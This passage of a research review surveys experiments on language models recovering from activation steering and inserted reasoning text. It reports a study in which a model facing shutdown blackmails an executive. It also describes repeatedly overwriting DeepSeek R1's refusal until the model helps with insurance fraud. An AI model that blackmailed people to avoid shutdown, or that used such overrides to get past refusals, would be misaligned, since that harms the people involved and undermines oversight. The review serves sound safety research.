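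h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each entry in the dictionary is a feature, with a direction d and an activity f. For any token, f is zero for nearly all features. Many features correspond to a recognisable subject, such as culinary terms. McKenzie and colleagues steered toward a feature by using its direction as the steering vector at every token the model generated.

The researchers drew features at random after applying two filters. The first removed the 100 features that were most active in the model's normal answers to the question, so that the steering would be irrelevant to the question. The second removed features with abstract labels, where labels existed, because models have trouble recognising abstract steering as abnormal. The experiment therefore favours steering that produces obviously misplaced text.

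Features differ in how strongly they affect a model, so the researchers set a separate steering strength, α, for each one. They searched for the value at which first attempts averaged 30 points out of 100. This calibration is approximate because most answers were either largely on topic or completely derailed.

Another language model, Claude 4.5 Haiku, judged the answers. It split each answer into attempts wherever the steered model explicitly started over, then scored each attempt from 0 to 100 for addressing the question and avoiding the steered topic. A run counted as a successful recovery if the last attempt scored higher than the first. When four other judge models regraded 1,000 responses, the judges agreed 90% to 96% of the time on whether an answer contained more than one attempt.

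In one run, Llama-3.3-70B was asked to explain how to calculate probability while the researchers steered it with a feature for lists of human body positions. Its first attempt began with standing, sitting and lying down, and scored 0 points. The model then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave an explanation of probability, which scored 75. The steering still had some effect, because the new explanation included a stray reference to Snell's law, which describes how light bends.

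### How often models recover

Llama-3.3-70B restarted its answer in 7.4% of 4,877 steered runs and recovered in 3.8%. The four smaller models restarted in at most 1.2% of runs and recovered in fewer than 1%. No model restarted in any of the 7,892 runs without steering, so the steering must have contributed to the restarts.

McKenzie and colleagues can't tell whether size, architecture or training explains the gap between the models. They also chose some of the steering layers because the effect appeared clearly there, so the rates describe fairly favourable conditions. For example, they steered Llama-3.3-70B at layer 33, although its feature dictionary came from layer 50.

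About half of the restarts led to a higher score, counting any gain, however small. If a restart only gave the model a second try of the same average quality, about half of the second tries could score higher by luck, so the 3.8% figure alone doesn't show that restarting improves the answer.

The figure also leaves out silent recoveries, because a model that returns to the question without announcing it counts as having made one attempt. McKenzie and colleagues tried a second judge that looked for any shift from off-topic to on-topic text, but it proved unreliable. A human rater gave an average of only 3.3 out of 10 to responses that the judge had rated 8 or more for recovery, and some of those responses had never gone off topic. The smaller models may therefore recover more often than their restart rates suggest, but nobody has a good estimate of how often.

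Recovery also depends on steering strength. In a test on Llama-3.3-70B, the researchers tried ten strengths, from well below the usual threshold to well above it. Restarts and successful recoveries were both most common slightly below the threshold, at 2.7% and 1.0% of runs. Weaker steering caused little drift to recover from, while stronger steering produced repetitive text. Both rates were lower than in the main experiment because this test applied the same strength to every feature, which was too strong for some and too weak for others. With about 226 runs at each strength, those rates amount to roughly six restarts and two recoveries. The evidence for a peak at intermediate strength is reasonable, but its exact position is uncertain.

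The effect doesn't depend on sparse autoencoders. The researchers also built steering vectors from Llama's activations on the titles of random Wikipedia articles, and the model recovered in 3.6% of 278 runs with these vectors (95% interval: 2.0% to 6.5%). These vectors still represent a topic, so they don't show how many restarts come from disturbance alone. Random vectors of equal length would help measure that, since noise can also make a model write "wait".

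### Does the model read its text or detect the push?

A steered model could restart because its off-topic text is now part of its input, and it corrects that text as it would any other bad paragraph. Alternatively, some process inside the model could respond to the disturbance in its activations. If the disturbance is removed but the text stays, the model should still restart under the first explanation but not under the second.

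McKenzie and colleagues tested this with prefilling. They took the first 500 to 2,000 characters of steered, off-topic answers, gave them to Llama-3.3-70B as the start of its own answer, and let it continue without steering.

| Condition | Runs with a restart | Restarts that improved the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Unsteered, first 500 characters supplied | 7.0% | about 95% |
| Unsteered, first 1,100 characters supplied | 13.5% | about 95% |
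| Unsteered, first 1,500 characters supplied | 11.3% | about 95% |
| Unsteered, first 2,000 characters supplied | 11.9% | about 95% |
| Steered throughout, same questions, no text supplied | 2–3% | about 50% |

Off-topic text is therefore enough to trigger a restart. This means an internal steering detector isn't needed to explain why a steered model writes "wait", though steered models may also restart for reasons other than the text they read. Continued steering can explain why the steered model succeeds less often, since it is still being pushed off topic after it restarts, while the unsteered model can write a normal answer.

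More surprisingly, the steered model restarted less often. Perhaps steering makes the off-topic text seem relevant. The comparison isn't exact, because the researchers needed long off-topic passages and so left out questions on which the steered model had corrected itself early. This lowered its restart rate from 7.4% to between 2% and 3%. A better-controlled test would supply the same text and keep the steering on.

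After restarting, a steered model still has to stay on topic while steering affects every token. The on-topic text it has already written should help, because it makes further on-topic text more likely. To measure how much it helps, McKenzie and colleagues compared 447 recoveries by Llama-3.3-70B with two other kinds of steered text. In one, the model started with no prefix. In the other, it continued from an on-topic passage generated without steering and matched in length to the text after the correction. A judge scored the steered text for relevance, on a scale not comparable with the earlier scores.

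| Steered text | Mean relevance score |
|---|---|
| Written with no prefix | 8.7 |
| Continued from a supplied on-topic passage | 30.4 |
| Written after the model's own correction | 54.5 |

The supplied passage raised the score by about 22 points, and the model's own correction raised it by about 46. Recent on-topic text therefore seems to explain roughly half of the improvement. McKenzie and colleagues consider the other half the main open question and suggest several explanations. A correction may provide better context than a generic on-topic passage. Correcting may also engage other mechanisms in the network, or the model may use the disturbance itself to identify which direction to suppress.

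Selection could also explain part of the gap. The 447 cases were all successful recoveries, so their last attempts had already scored higher than their first, while the other two conditions used new, unfiltered samples. If some steered answers end up on topic by chance, selecting them raises the average even if the correction itself has no special effect. Rerunning the steered model many times from just after the word "wait" and keeping every result would remove this advantage. Until someone does that, the prefilling result is better supported than the claim that the model actively resists the steering.

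### Changing the restart rate

McKenzie and colleagues looked for internal causes by comparing Llama-3.3-70B's feature activity on correctly matched questions and answers with its activity on shuffled pairs. They found 26 features that distinguished the two. They then removed these features' contribution while steering the model, and separately tested the effect of adding an instruction to the prompt.

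| Condition, Llama-3.3-70B | Runs with a restart | Successful recoveries |
|---|---|---|
| Steered, nothing else changed | 7.4% | 3.8% |
| Steered, the 26 features removed | 5.5% | 2.8% |
| Steered, 26 random features removed | 7.9% | 4.2% |
| Steered, instruction to get back on track | 31.7% | 14.8% |

Removing the 26 features reduced restarts by a quarter, while removing random features with similar activity did not reduce them. The features seem to contribute to restarts, but most restarts still happened without them.

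The features' role is less clear. About half showed no clear difference in activity on the shuffled pairs or were less active on them, which suggests that the features are not all simple detectors of off-topic text. The researchers also tested 20 new questions, removing either the features that were more active off topic or those that were more active on topic. Both changes appeared to reduce recoveries by a similar amount, but the numbers are small. The unmodified model recovered about 12 times in 239 runs, compared with 7 to 9 times in each set of runs with features removed.

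Across 146 recoveries, the 26 features were 4.4 times as active during the off-topic passage as in runs that needed no correction. They were still 2.1 times as active after the model returned to the question. They may have been responding to the continued steering or to the off-topic text that remained in the context.

Instructing the model to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off topic had a much larger effect. Restarts became more than four times as common, but still only about half of them succeeded. McKenzie and colleagues don't treat this increase as evidence that the prompt activates an existing monitoring process, because the prompt may just make phrases like "wait" more likely.

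Fine-tuning had the same limit. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B on answers, written by Claude Sonnet 4.5, that went off topic, admitted the mistake and then addressed the question. They excluded the off-topic parts from the training objective so that the model would learn only to correct itself. As the share of these examples rose from 10% to 90%, the model restarted more often under steering, but the success rate of the restarts stayed flat. They tested only one training recipe on one small model, and training the model while it is being steered might work better.

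### Can a model detect the steering itself?

The prefilling result shows that a model can restart when there is no steering to detect, but it doesn't show that models are unable to detect steering. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026), which first appeared in October 2025, tested this ability in Anthropic's Claude models.

Lindsey told each model that a researcher might inject "thoughts" into its activations, then asked whether it detected one and what it was about. On some trials he added a vector for a concept such as "dust" or "poetry", and on others he added nothing. To succeed, the model had to remain coherent, report an injection before mentioning the concept, and name the concept correctly. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time. The production models gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection.

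The order of events matters because a model that has just written three sentences about dust could infer the injection by reading them. Lindsey therefore requires what he calls internality, meaning that the internal state must influence the report without passing through the model's own output. He also requires the report to be accurate, to change when the internal state changes, and to come from an internal representation of that state. He acknowledges that his experiments give only indirect evidence for the last requirement.

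One of the failures looks much like a recovery from steering. With "amphitheaters" injected at a late layer, Opus 4.1 first denied detecting anything. It then began to describe its normal state, wrote "amphitheaters" mid-sentence, broke off with "wait, that's odd", and reported an injection. Lindsey counts this as a failure because the model reported the injection only after writing the word. The restarts in the Llama-3.3-70B experiments would fail his test for the same reason.

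### What the reports track

Open models can do something similar. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment with 821 concepts on Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. At the best layer, Qwen reported an injection in 54% of coherent trials and Llama in 32%, but neither model named the right concept more than 14% of the time at any layer. When Qwen named a wrong concept, it was "apple" 75% of the time. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models can detect that something is unusual without identifying what it is. Neither model gave a false alarm in its control trials (30 for Qwen and 50 for Llama), although zero in 30 is compatible with a true rate of nearly 10%.

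Detection and naming also seem to use different parts of the network. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traced detection in Gemma 3 27B to a two-stage process. Some features soon after the injection respond to disturbances in many directions and suppress later features that would otherwise make the model answer "no". Naming the concept depends mostly on separate mechanisms in later layers. Lederman and Mahowald found a related split. When they stopped injecting before the answer began, the model named the right concept much less often. The steering may therefore produce many of the correct names by pushing the concept's word into the answer.

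A model may also register an injection without reporting it. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* removed from Gemma's activations the direction associated with refusing requests, and detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from zero to 7.3%. *Latent Introspection* (2026) turned the steering off before Qwen2.5-Coder-32B wrote anything, so that the output could not reveal the injection, and found internal signs of detection that the final layers suppress. The 20% success rate for Opus 4.1 therefore measures what the model reports, which may be less than what it registers.

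Some of the apparent detection may be a bias toward saying yes, which *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) lists among the known problems with yes-or-no tests. When Lindsey injected concepts into Opus 4.1 while asking unrelated questions whose answer was no, the model did not say yes more often. The control results for Qwen were less reassuring. At one setting with a high detection rate, the model claimed to feel as though it had hands in 29% of trials. When Lederman and Mahowald asked it whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow, it said yes 16% of the time. Both rates were below the detection rate at that setting, but they are too high to assume that every reported detection was real. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) avoids this problem by asking which of two sentences contains the injection, so a tendency to say yes gives the model no advantage.

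Small changes in wording can also decide the result. *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) injected concepts into models that can process images and asked them to distinguish the injected concept from what they saw. With the standard prompt, Gemma 3 27B succeeded in 34.7% of trials. When the prompt asked about the injection first and the image second, the model never succeeded. Neither version produced a false alarm in 62 trials without an injection, so the detection rate can change with the wording even when there are no false alarms.

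In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) raise a more basic objection. In Lindsey's design, "something was injected into my activations" and "something is unusual" are true on exactly the same trials, so the results can't show which one the model detects. They added a condition with no injection, in which the prompt told the model it was obsessed with some concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B detected real injections at rates well above their false alarms, but they often labelled these prompts as injections too. Even with an explicit option for prompt manipulation, neither model could reliably tell the two apart.

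Singh and colleagues conclude that the reports may reflect general sensitivity to anything unusual. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) replies that detecting an anomaly can be the first stage of introspection, and tests whether models can also report the position of an injection. The dispute matters less for recovery from steering than for claims about self-knowledge, because a general signal that something is wrong could be enough to make a model reconsider.

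Such a signal wouldn't help the model much in choosing what to suppress. If models usually can't tell which concept a researcher has injected, they probably aren't using the disturbance to work out exactly which direction to oppose. This counts only somewhat against one of the explanations for sustained recovery, since the network might use information that doesn't reach its verbal reports.

### Does detecting the steering help?

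Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, trained seven models to report injected concepts and then tested whether the training made them harder to steer. The best model detected 95.5% of injections of concepts it had not seen in training, and the reasoning model QwQ 32B detected 94.8%. No model gave a false alarm on clean inputs.

For five of the seven models, excluding QwQ, they then built vectors that pushed toward a particular wrong answer on 150 factual questions. All five gave the targeted wrong answer more often after detection training than before it. The increase ranged from 4 percentage points in Qwen 2.5 7B to 25 in Gemma 2 9B.

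This doesn't establish that being able to detect steering makes a model easier to steer. At the highest steering strength, 55% of the original Qwen 2.5 32B's responses were incoherent, and an incoherent response can't contain the targeted answer. The trained models stayed fluent, so they had more chances to give it. Detection training also damaged other abilities. Gemma 2 9B, which showed the largest increase, fell from 82.8% to 13.0% on a test of school mathematics.

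The experiment shows that a model can learn to report steering without learning to resist it. Fonseca Rivera and Africa propose that the training turns the disturbance into a signal for the verbal report, and that this signal does not cancel the disturbance's effect on other outputs. They suggest training models directly to answer correctly under steering, but did not test this.

Experiments on Llama-3.3-70B also suggest that ignorance of the steering isn't the main obstacle to recovery. McKenzie and colleagues tried some prompts that told the model a feature was steering it, named the feature, and instructed the model to ignore it. These prompts improved recovery, but less than the plain instruction to get back on track, which didn't mention steering.

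Steering may even make off-topic text harder for a model to reject. In another experiment, Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 for the first word that came to mind after a sentence, but filled in the model's answer himself with an unrelated word such as "bread". When he asked whether the model had meant to say it, the model usually called it an accident. If he had injected the concept of bread into the model's activations before that word, the model was more likely to say the word was intentional, and it sometimes made up a reason for choosing it. Injecting the concept after the word had no such effect.

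This could explain why Llama-3.3-70B restarted less often under steering than when it read the same kind of text without steering. Steering introduces the concept before the off-topic words appear, so the words fit the model's earlier activations. The two experiments used different models and tasks, and nobody has tested the connection directly. If this explanation is correct, steering both produces the unwanted text and weakens one of the signals that could lead the model to reject it.

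### Tests on reasoning models

Most of this research doesn't examine reasoning. None of the five models that McKenzie and colleagues tested writes a long reasoning trace before answering. Lederman and Mahowald turned off Qwen's thinking mode, and Singh and colleagues took the first word of the response as the model's verdict. Fonseca Rivera and Africa trained a reasoning model to detect steering but didn't include that model in their resistance test on factual questions.

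The closest evidence comes from *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model* (2025) by Goodfire, a company that develops tools for studying the internals of AI models. Goodfire trained sparse autoencoders on the full 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek R1. Normally, increasing the steering strength makes a model increasingly fixated on the steered concept until its output becomes incoherent. With some features, however, R1 showed the steered behaviour at moderate strengths, returned to its original behaviour at higher ones, and became incoherent only when the strength was increased further. Examples included a division feature applied to the question "What is 1024 times 2?" and a feature for answering quickly applied to a question about the meaning of life.

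Goodfire's working hypothesis is that when R1's activations are too disturbed, the model implicitly recognises that it is confused and corrects course. It suggests that training in reasoning may encourage this, because a reasoning model has to recognise when an approach isn't working. However, Goodfire compared separate runs at different steering strengths, whereas the recoveries in Llama-3.3-70B happened within a single answer. R1 could return to its original behaviour at high strength without reconsidering anything in its trace, for example if later layers respond differently to very strong steering. Goodfire says it hasn't studied the effect systematically, and it gives no rates.

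R1's pattern also differs from that of Llama-3.3-70B. Llama recovered most often just below the usual steering strength and less often above it, whereas R1 returned to its original behaviour when the steering was stronger than the level that worked. A random-vector control and repeated runs at each strength would help show whether the two effects have anything in common.

Goodfire found that steering R1 from the first token of its trace didn't work. The researchers had to wait until the model had written an opening such as "Okay, so the user has asked a question about". More than 95% of R1's English traces begin with "Okay", and Goodfire suspects that the model treats this opening as part of the prompt. If an experimenter testing for reversion finds no effect on the model's leaning during those first words, the steering may not have started to work yet, so the result shouldn't count as evidence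 that the reasoning resisted it.

Repeating the Llama-3.3-70B experiment with a reasoning model would also require a different measure. The original design benefits from unsteered models never restarting, but unsteered reasoning models restart all the time. Researchers would therefore have to compare how far steered and unsteered traces move toward the steered topic, then repeat the prefilling and matched-prefix tests.

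### From topics to choices

The prefilling test suggests that visible off-topic text triggers many of the restarts. Steering toward a preference may trigger fewer, because a preference, unlike an off-topic concept, can affect the text without making any line visibly wrong.

How the features were filtered supports the same concern. McKenzie and colleagues removed abstract features because models rarely recognise that kind of steering as abnormal, and a preference is closer to an abstract feature than to a list of body positions. Their 3.8% recovery rate therefore can't be used as an estimate for steered choices, where the rate could well be lower. They list steering toward harmful content and steering related to honesty as open questions. According to *Introducing the AE Alignment Podcast*, a grant from the UK AI Security Institute now supports their continuing work.

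## How well do models recover from foreign text in their reasoning?

Researchers can also influence a reasoning model by stopping it partway through its trace, changing or adding some text, and letting it continue. They insert the text only once, though it stays in the context. If the model contradicts it, the contradiction stays in the context too and can outweigh it. With a steering vector, however, the software adds αv at every token, including the tokens of any correction. Later layers may offset some of the effect, but the model can't turn the vector off through what it writes.

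Inserted text is also easier to check than a concept injected into the activations, because a model that finds a stray sentence about antibiotics in its trace can compare it with the prompt. In *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests* (2026), experimenters asked a 7B distill of R1 for a haiku about a quark and injected the concept of antibiotics into its activations. The model wrote in its trace that the user had since corrected the topic to antibiotics. In another run, it wrote "Wait, something is off" but still ended up on the injected topic.

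Models should therefore usually recover more easily from inserted text than from steering. The prefilling test on Llama-3.3-70B is consistent with this, since the model restarted more often after reading off-topic text than while steering continued.

### Changing one step

Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) report the largest experiment of this kind in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* They took correct traces from nine open reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters and cut each trace at 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of its length. They made one of seven edits at the cut, then had the same model finish the trace eight times. The traces came from 600 mathematics, 231 science and 326 logic problems that every model had solved. In total, the models wrote about 2.9 million continuations.

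| Edit | What the researchers did | Median change in trace length |
|---|---|---|
| Correct step | Added one valid step written by another model | +6% |
| Paraphrase | Reworded the whole trace up to the cut | −37% |
| Random characters | Scrambled the last step until it was unreadable | +18% |
| Encyclopedia text | Replaced the last step with an unrelated Wikipedia paragraph | +158% |
| Wrong step | Added a plausible but faulty step | +16% |
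| False fact | Added an invented mathematical statement | +20% |
| Unrelated opening | Replaced the last step with the start of a trace on another topic | +35% |

The main measure was the share of problems on which at least five of the eight continuations reached the right answer. Most models scored close to 100% after every type of edit in all three domains. Edits near the start of the trace lowered scores more than later ones, and the 1.5B model recovered least often.

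Von Recum and colleagues also inserted up to five wrong steps into the logic traces, starting 30% of the way through and leaving a paragraph of the model's own reasoning between them.

| Model | Correct after one wrong step | Correct after five |
|---|---|---|
| R1 Distill Qwen 1.5B | 63.4% | 45.6% |
| R1 Distill Qwen 7B | 94.2% | 84.9% |
| R1 Distill Qwen 14B | 98.4% | 93.4% |
| R1 Distill Qwen 32B | 98.9% | 94.7% |
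| QwQ 32B | 99.8% | 99.1% |

Recovery depended much more on the model that continued the trace than on the one that started it. QwQ 32B recovered on 97% of problems when it continued edited traces from the 1.5B model. The 1.5B model recovered on 67% when it continued QwQ's edited traces, about the same as when it continued its own.

These rates are for problems well within the models' abilities. Choosing such problems keeps ordinary failures from being mistaken for damage from the edit, but it also means every model already has a strong tendency to reach the right answer. The selection may not rule out all ordinary failures for the 1.5B model, which could fail some of these problems on a second attempt even without an edit.

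Recovery also made traces longer. The encyclopedia text lengthened them by more than 200% on average wherever the researchers inserted it, although much of that average comes from the 1.5B model and Phi-4-reasoning-plus, whose traces both grew by over 600%. Phi-4-reasoning-plus wrote about five times as much even after a correct step, so repairing errors can't explain all of its extra text.

### How much does doubt help?

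In one edited trace, a paragraph about slavery interrupted the 14B distill's reasoning on a problem about a two-digit number. The model wrote "Wait, hold on", noted that the paragraph had nothing to do with the problem, and resumed solving it. To see how common such reactions were, von Recum and colleagues used a classifier to find sentences that cast doubt on the preceding reasoning. These made up 15.3% of sentences in unedited traces. Their share rose right after most edits, especially those that added noise or misleading text, and returned to normal within about five sentences.

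The models expressed doubt about correct steps as well as errors. After one correct step from another model, the 14B distill wrote "Wait", checked the step and accepted it. Traces that ended at the right answer contained only slightly more doubt than those that didn't.

Paraphrasing had the opposite effect. It removed many of the hedges from the earlier text, and the models continued in the same assertive style, with doubt in only 7.6% of sentences. It also reduced accuracy more consistently than any other edit. Von Recum and colleagues conclude that expressions of doubt are a central part of recovery. Other explanations are possible, since paraphrasing changed the whole trace up to the cut while most other edits changed one step. A language-model judge also rated 2% to 8% of the paraphrases, depending on the domain, as not equivalent to the original.

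Adding "Wait" after each edit is a more direct test. On the logic problems, it raised the recovery rate by 20.5 percentage points when the edit was an unrelated opening at the 10% mark. After a wrong step or a false fact, it added about one point at most, partly because recovery was already close to 100%. Adding "Wait" seems to help most when a model has started following the wrong topic.

### When the foreign text comes first

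Models do much worse when the foreign text replaces the beginning of their reasoning. In *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) prefilled the trace with empty rambling, reasoning about an unrelated question, reasoning about a slightly altered question, or a wrong solution. They left the trace open so the model could change course. Accuracy fell with every type of text across five R1 distills from 7B to 70B, by up to 92% of its original value.

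The models could usually identify the text as useless. When Yang and colleagues showed them an unrelated trace and asked whether it addressed the question, the larger models answered correctly almost every time. They still followed the same kind of text when it appeared as their own reasoning.

Yang and colleagues read 30 failures in which the 70B model had been given the first tenth of an unrelated trace. In 28, the model continued with the foreign topic. It stopped to reconsider at least once in 29 of the 30, but only to check a detail within that topic, so counting uses of "wait" would have made these runs look like attempts to recover.

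They also read 30 successes. The model noticed the mismatch during its trace in 16 of them and got the answer by luck in five. In the other nine, it returned to the original question only while writing its response after the trace. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) also reports that models often give a correct final answer despite an error inserted into the trace. Looking only for corrections inside the trace therefore misses some recoveries.

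The most likely reason for the gap between the two experiments is how much of the model's own reasoning remained. Von Recum and colleagues usually changed one step and kept the earlier reasoning, so the model had something to return to, while Yang and colleagues kept only the prompt. Yang and colleagues also used problems that were harder for the models, because they didn't limit the set to problems that every model had solved.

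Larger models recovered better from a single bad step, but after a short unrelated opening, the smallest distilled model scored 1.3 times as high as the largest. Yang and colleagues found the same tendency in two other model families. Adding "But wait, let me think again" after a wrong solution or a full trace about the altered question raised accuracy by 15 to 34 points, but only to about half its normal level at most.

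### Errors that a model leaves in its own answer

A model may fail to correct an error because it can't solve the problem or because it doesn't try. To separate these causes, Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, placed the same error either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own answer. Told by the user that 1 + 1 is 3, a model explains that the answer is 2. Given the same statement as its own, it may simply stop there. Tsui measures the gap as

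blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's answer / accuracy with the error in the user's message)

A blind spot of 0% means it makes no difference where the error appears, and 100% means the model never recovers from the error in its own answer. Across 14 models without reasoning training, the average was 64.5%. Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%, so the models could usually correct these errors but didn't start to on their own.

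Tsui traces the blind spot to training data. In the ordinary instruction datasets he examined, the median example contained no words such as "wait" or "however", while the medians in two large sets of reasoning traces were 30 and 170. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 reasoning traces cut its blind spot by 76%, although the test problems were mathematical and nearly all the traces were about other subjects.

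Models trained to reason have a small blind spot on average, meaning they are slightly worse at correcting errors in their own answers than errors from the user. Sometimes the blind spot is negative, and they are better at correcting their own. There are exceptions even on the easiest questions, where the 8B Llama distill of R1 gave the right answer 91% of the time when the error came from the user and 46% when it was in the model's own answer.

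Activation steering can also prompt models to correct themselves. Tsui built a steering vector by comparing a model's activations when an error was in the user's message with its activations when the same error was in its own output. Steering toward the user-error state made two models, of 7 and 8 billion parameters, correct more of their own errors, while a random vector of equal length mostly had no such effect. Adding "Wait" barely moved the activations in the direction of Tsui's vector, so the word must work mainly through another mechanism.

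The 64.5% figure applies to errors written by someone else, which may be easier to spot than a model's own. When Tsui moved real model errors into the user's message, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. The models may have lacked the knowledge to catch the rest.

A model's activations can also contain information about an error that the model does not use. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) trained a probe to predict from a model's activations whether a trace was correct. It scored 0.95, where 0.5 is guessing. The models, however, rated their confidence in wrong traces at 4.55 out of 5, almost as high as the 4.87 for correct ones. The probe already scored 0.79 at the first step, so its predictions may partly reflect how hard the question is. Yuan and colleagues could not use the signal to repair the errors.

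### Inserted sentences in an open decision

These tests all have right answers, but *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) studied a decision. In its main scenario, a model acting as a company's AI assistant learns from emails that an executive plans to wipe it and is having an affair. In some runs, the model blackmails the executive. The researchers inserted sentences that might discourage this, such as expressions of doubt or ethical concern, and measured how the final decision changed.

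Macar and colleagues found that handwritten sentences, sentences from other models, and sentences from the same model's other traces had almost no effect on the blackmail rate. They then had the model write many possible next sentences at the same point and kept those with the intended meaning. These sentences changed the decision much more, and in some cases eliminated blackmail.

In the blackmail scenario, 65% of the handwritten sentences shifted the model's plan in the next 128 characters, compared with 67% of the sentences the model had written for that point, but only the latter had a large effect on the decision. The model seems to have reverted after the handwritten sentences, although the researchers measured the immediate effect from the wording, not from the probability of blackmail. Fit with the context seems to matter more than authorship, because the model's own sentences from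 other traces also had little effect.

Removing an idea from a model's reasoning can be as hard as adding one, because the model may write it again. Macar and colleagues deleted sentences and counted how many times they had to regenerate the text before the idea stopped reappearing. Statements about self-preservation disappeared after one to four rounds and had almost no influence on the model's decision. Plans took more rounds to remove, and removing them affected the decision more.

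They also showed that a bias can persist without the model correcting it. They gave a 14B distill of R1 multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint, such as a professor's opinion, and selected 40 traces that ended at the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then removed the hint from the prompt, supplied the first part of each trace, and had the model finish it 100 times. The more of the trace they supplied, the more often the model chose the hinted answer. A high rate near the end is unsurprising, because all the selected traces reached that answer, but the rate usually rose gradually rather than jumping at a single sentence. The model also wrote "wait" 30% less often when it had a hint.

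This may be the closest parallel to a steered trace. The hint made many small choices slightly more likely, and each resulting sentence was plausible enough that an unhinted model didn't immediately object. (Whether a trace written under activation steering works the same way after the vector is off is a separate question.)

### Making inserted text last

Repetition is one way to keep an edit from fading. In 2026, researchers compared three ways of editing traces in five settings, including the blackmail scenario. The first was to insert a prewritten sentence at random points, about once in every tenth of the trace. The second was to replace phrases such as "I should refuse" with prewritten text, and the third was to regenerate the text until those phrases disappeared. Random insertion generally worked best, and regeneration had little effect.

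This result seems to contradict Macar and colleagues, but they kept only regenerated sentences with a new meaning. The method here only ruled out certain phrases, so the model could express the same plan in other words.

Replacing a model's reasoning more than once can keep it from recovering. In one example, DeepSeek R1 was considering a request for advice on insurance fraud, and the software replaced its refusal with a promise to help. The model reconsidered and refused anyway. In a run with two such replacements, it stopped objecting and complied. Repeated insertions work a little like a steering vector, because they influence the model again after it has corrected itself.

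A single early reminder can have a lasting effect when it has the right content. *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps Away* (Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) tests a method called SafeThink on six models that reason about images and text. A second model scores each reasoning step for safety. If a step scores below a threshold, SafeThink discards it, adds "Wait, think safely" and lets the model try again. On one set of prompts designed to get around safety training, the share of successful attacks on one model fell from 69% to 6%.

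Ghosal and colleagues then allowed safety reminders only in the first few steps. Attack success fell steeply when reminders were added to the first one to three steps, then levelled off with more, which means the later reasoning mostly stayed safe without them. They suggest that the early steps set a plan that the rest of the trace follows. Adding "Wait, think again" instead didn't have this effect, so mentioning safety mattered more than pausing.

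SafeThink doesn't show that every sentence inserted early in a model's reasoning will have a lasting effect. The software also removes the unsafe step, so the model has less to return to, and the reminder asks for behaviour that the model's earlier training already encouraged. The effect of a reminder that conflicts with that training might fade much sooner.

### Does a checkable answer pull the model back?

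There is good reason to expect models to recover more easily from foreign text in a problem with a correct answer than in an open choice. The problem is still in the prompt, so the model can solve it again, and different correct methods lead to the same result. A wrong step is also likely to conflict with something later in the reasoning. If each later step had an independent 10% chance of exposing the error, only about 12% of errors would survive 20 steps. An open choice provides fewer such conflicts. A sentence in favour of option A adds one more consideration, and if the model starts over, it has no correct result to compare with.

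Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, show that starting from a correct solution doesn't guarantee recovery. They changed one step in correct worked solutions and recorded how often the model then reached a wrong answer. Gemma 2 9B, an ordinary chat model, did so in 3.9% of cases on school arithmetic, 22.3% on multiple-choice knowledge questions and 40.9% on a set of hard reasoning tasks. Human checks of a random sample found lower rates (0%, 15% and 24%), but the three kinds of task ranked the same way. On one of the harder arithmetic tasks, changing a number led to a wrong answer 64.5% of the time. To recover, the model seems to need a way to reach the answer that doesn't depend on the damaged step.

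A 7B distill of R1 went wrong less often, in 3% to 17% of cases depending on the task. However, Jia and Mu edited the solution the model writes after its trace, when its answer may already be fixed.

Across all the tasks, errors inserted a quarter of the way through led to wrong answers 33.5% of the time, compared with 22.5% for errors inserted three quarters of the way through. This doesn't fit the simple calculation above, because early errors leave more steps in which a conflict could appear. By the three-quarter point, the model has probably written enough correct work to finish without the damaged step.

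Models also recover from their own mistakes more often on some tasks with right answers than on others. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) reports that reasoning models recovered from 40.8% of detected failures on a mathematics benchmark but only 16.8% on a broad test of professional knowledge.

No experiment here directly compares checkable and open questions. Macar and colleagues come closest, because they also inserted sentences into mathematics traces. The model ignored 9% of the handwritten sentences in those traces, compared with 24.5% in the blackmail scenario. This suggests that foreign text initially affected the mathematics traces more, but it doesn't show how long the effect lasted.

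The blackmail result also shows that a model can return to its original choice on an open question. This may be because the situation in the prompt keeps pushing it toward the same decision, much as an arithmetic problem keeps leading to the same number. A fair test would therefore use problems that a model solves 90% of the time and dilemmas that it decides the same way 90% of the time. It would insert text with the same early effect on both and compare how much of that effect lasts. If the same amount lasted in both, the strength of the model's original leaning would matter more than whether anyone can check the answer.

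## When a decision is steered, does the reasoning resist it or justify it?

A model with access to tools has to decide whether each request needs one. The request and the list of tools usually favour one choice without forcing it, so the answer is less clear-cut than in an arithmetic problem but more so than in an open dilemma. Esakkiraja and colleagues steered this decision in two reasoning models and compared the steered traces with unsteered ones. When steering induced a tool call, the model nearly always invented support for the call or dismissed an obstacle to it. The trace usually showed no sign that the model had leaned towards the other option if steering left the original choice unchanged.

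Cox and colleagues found similar invented support in ordinary chat models. The one reasoning model they tested, GPT-OSS-20B, barely responded to steering, and it is still unclear why.

### Decisions that probes can read before the trace

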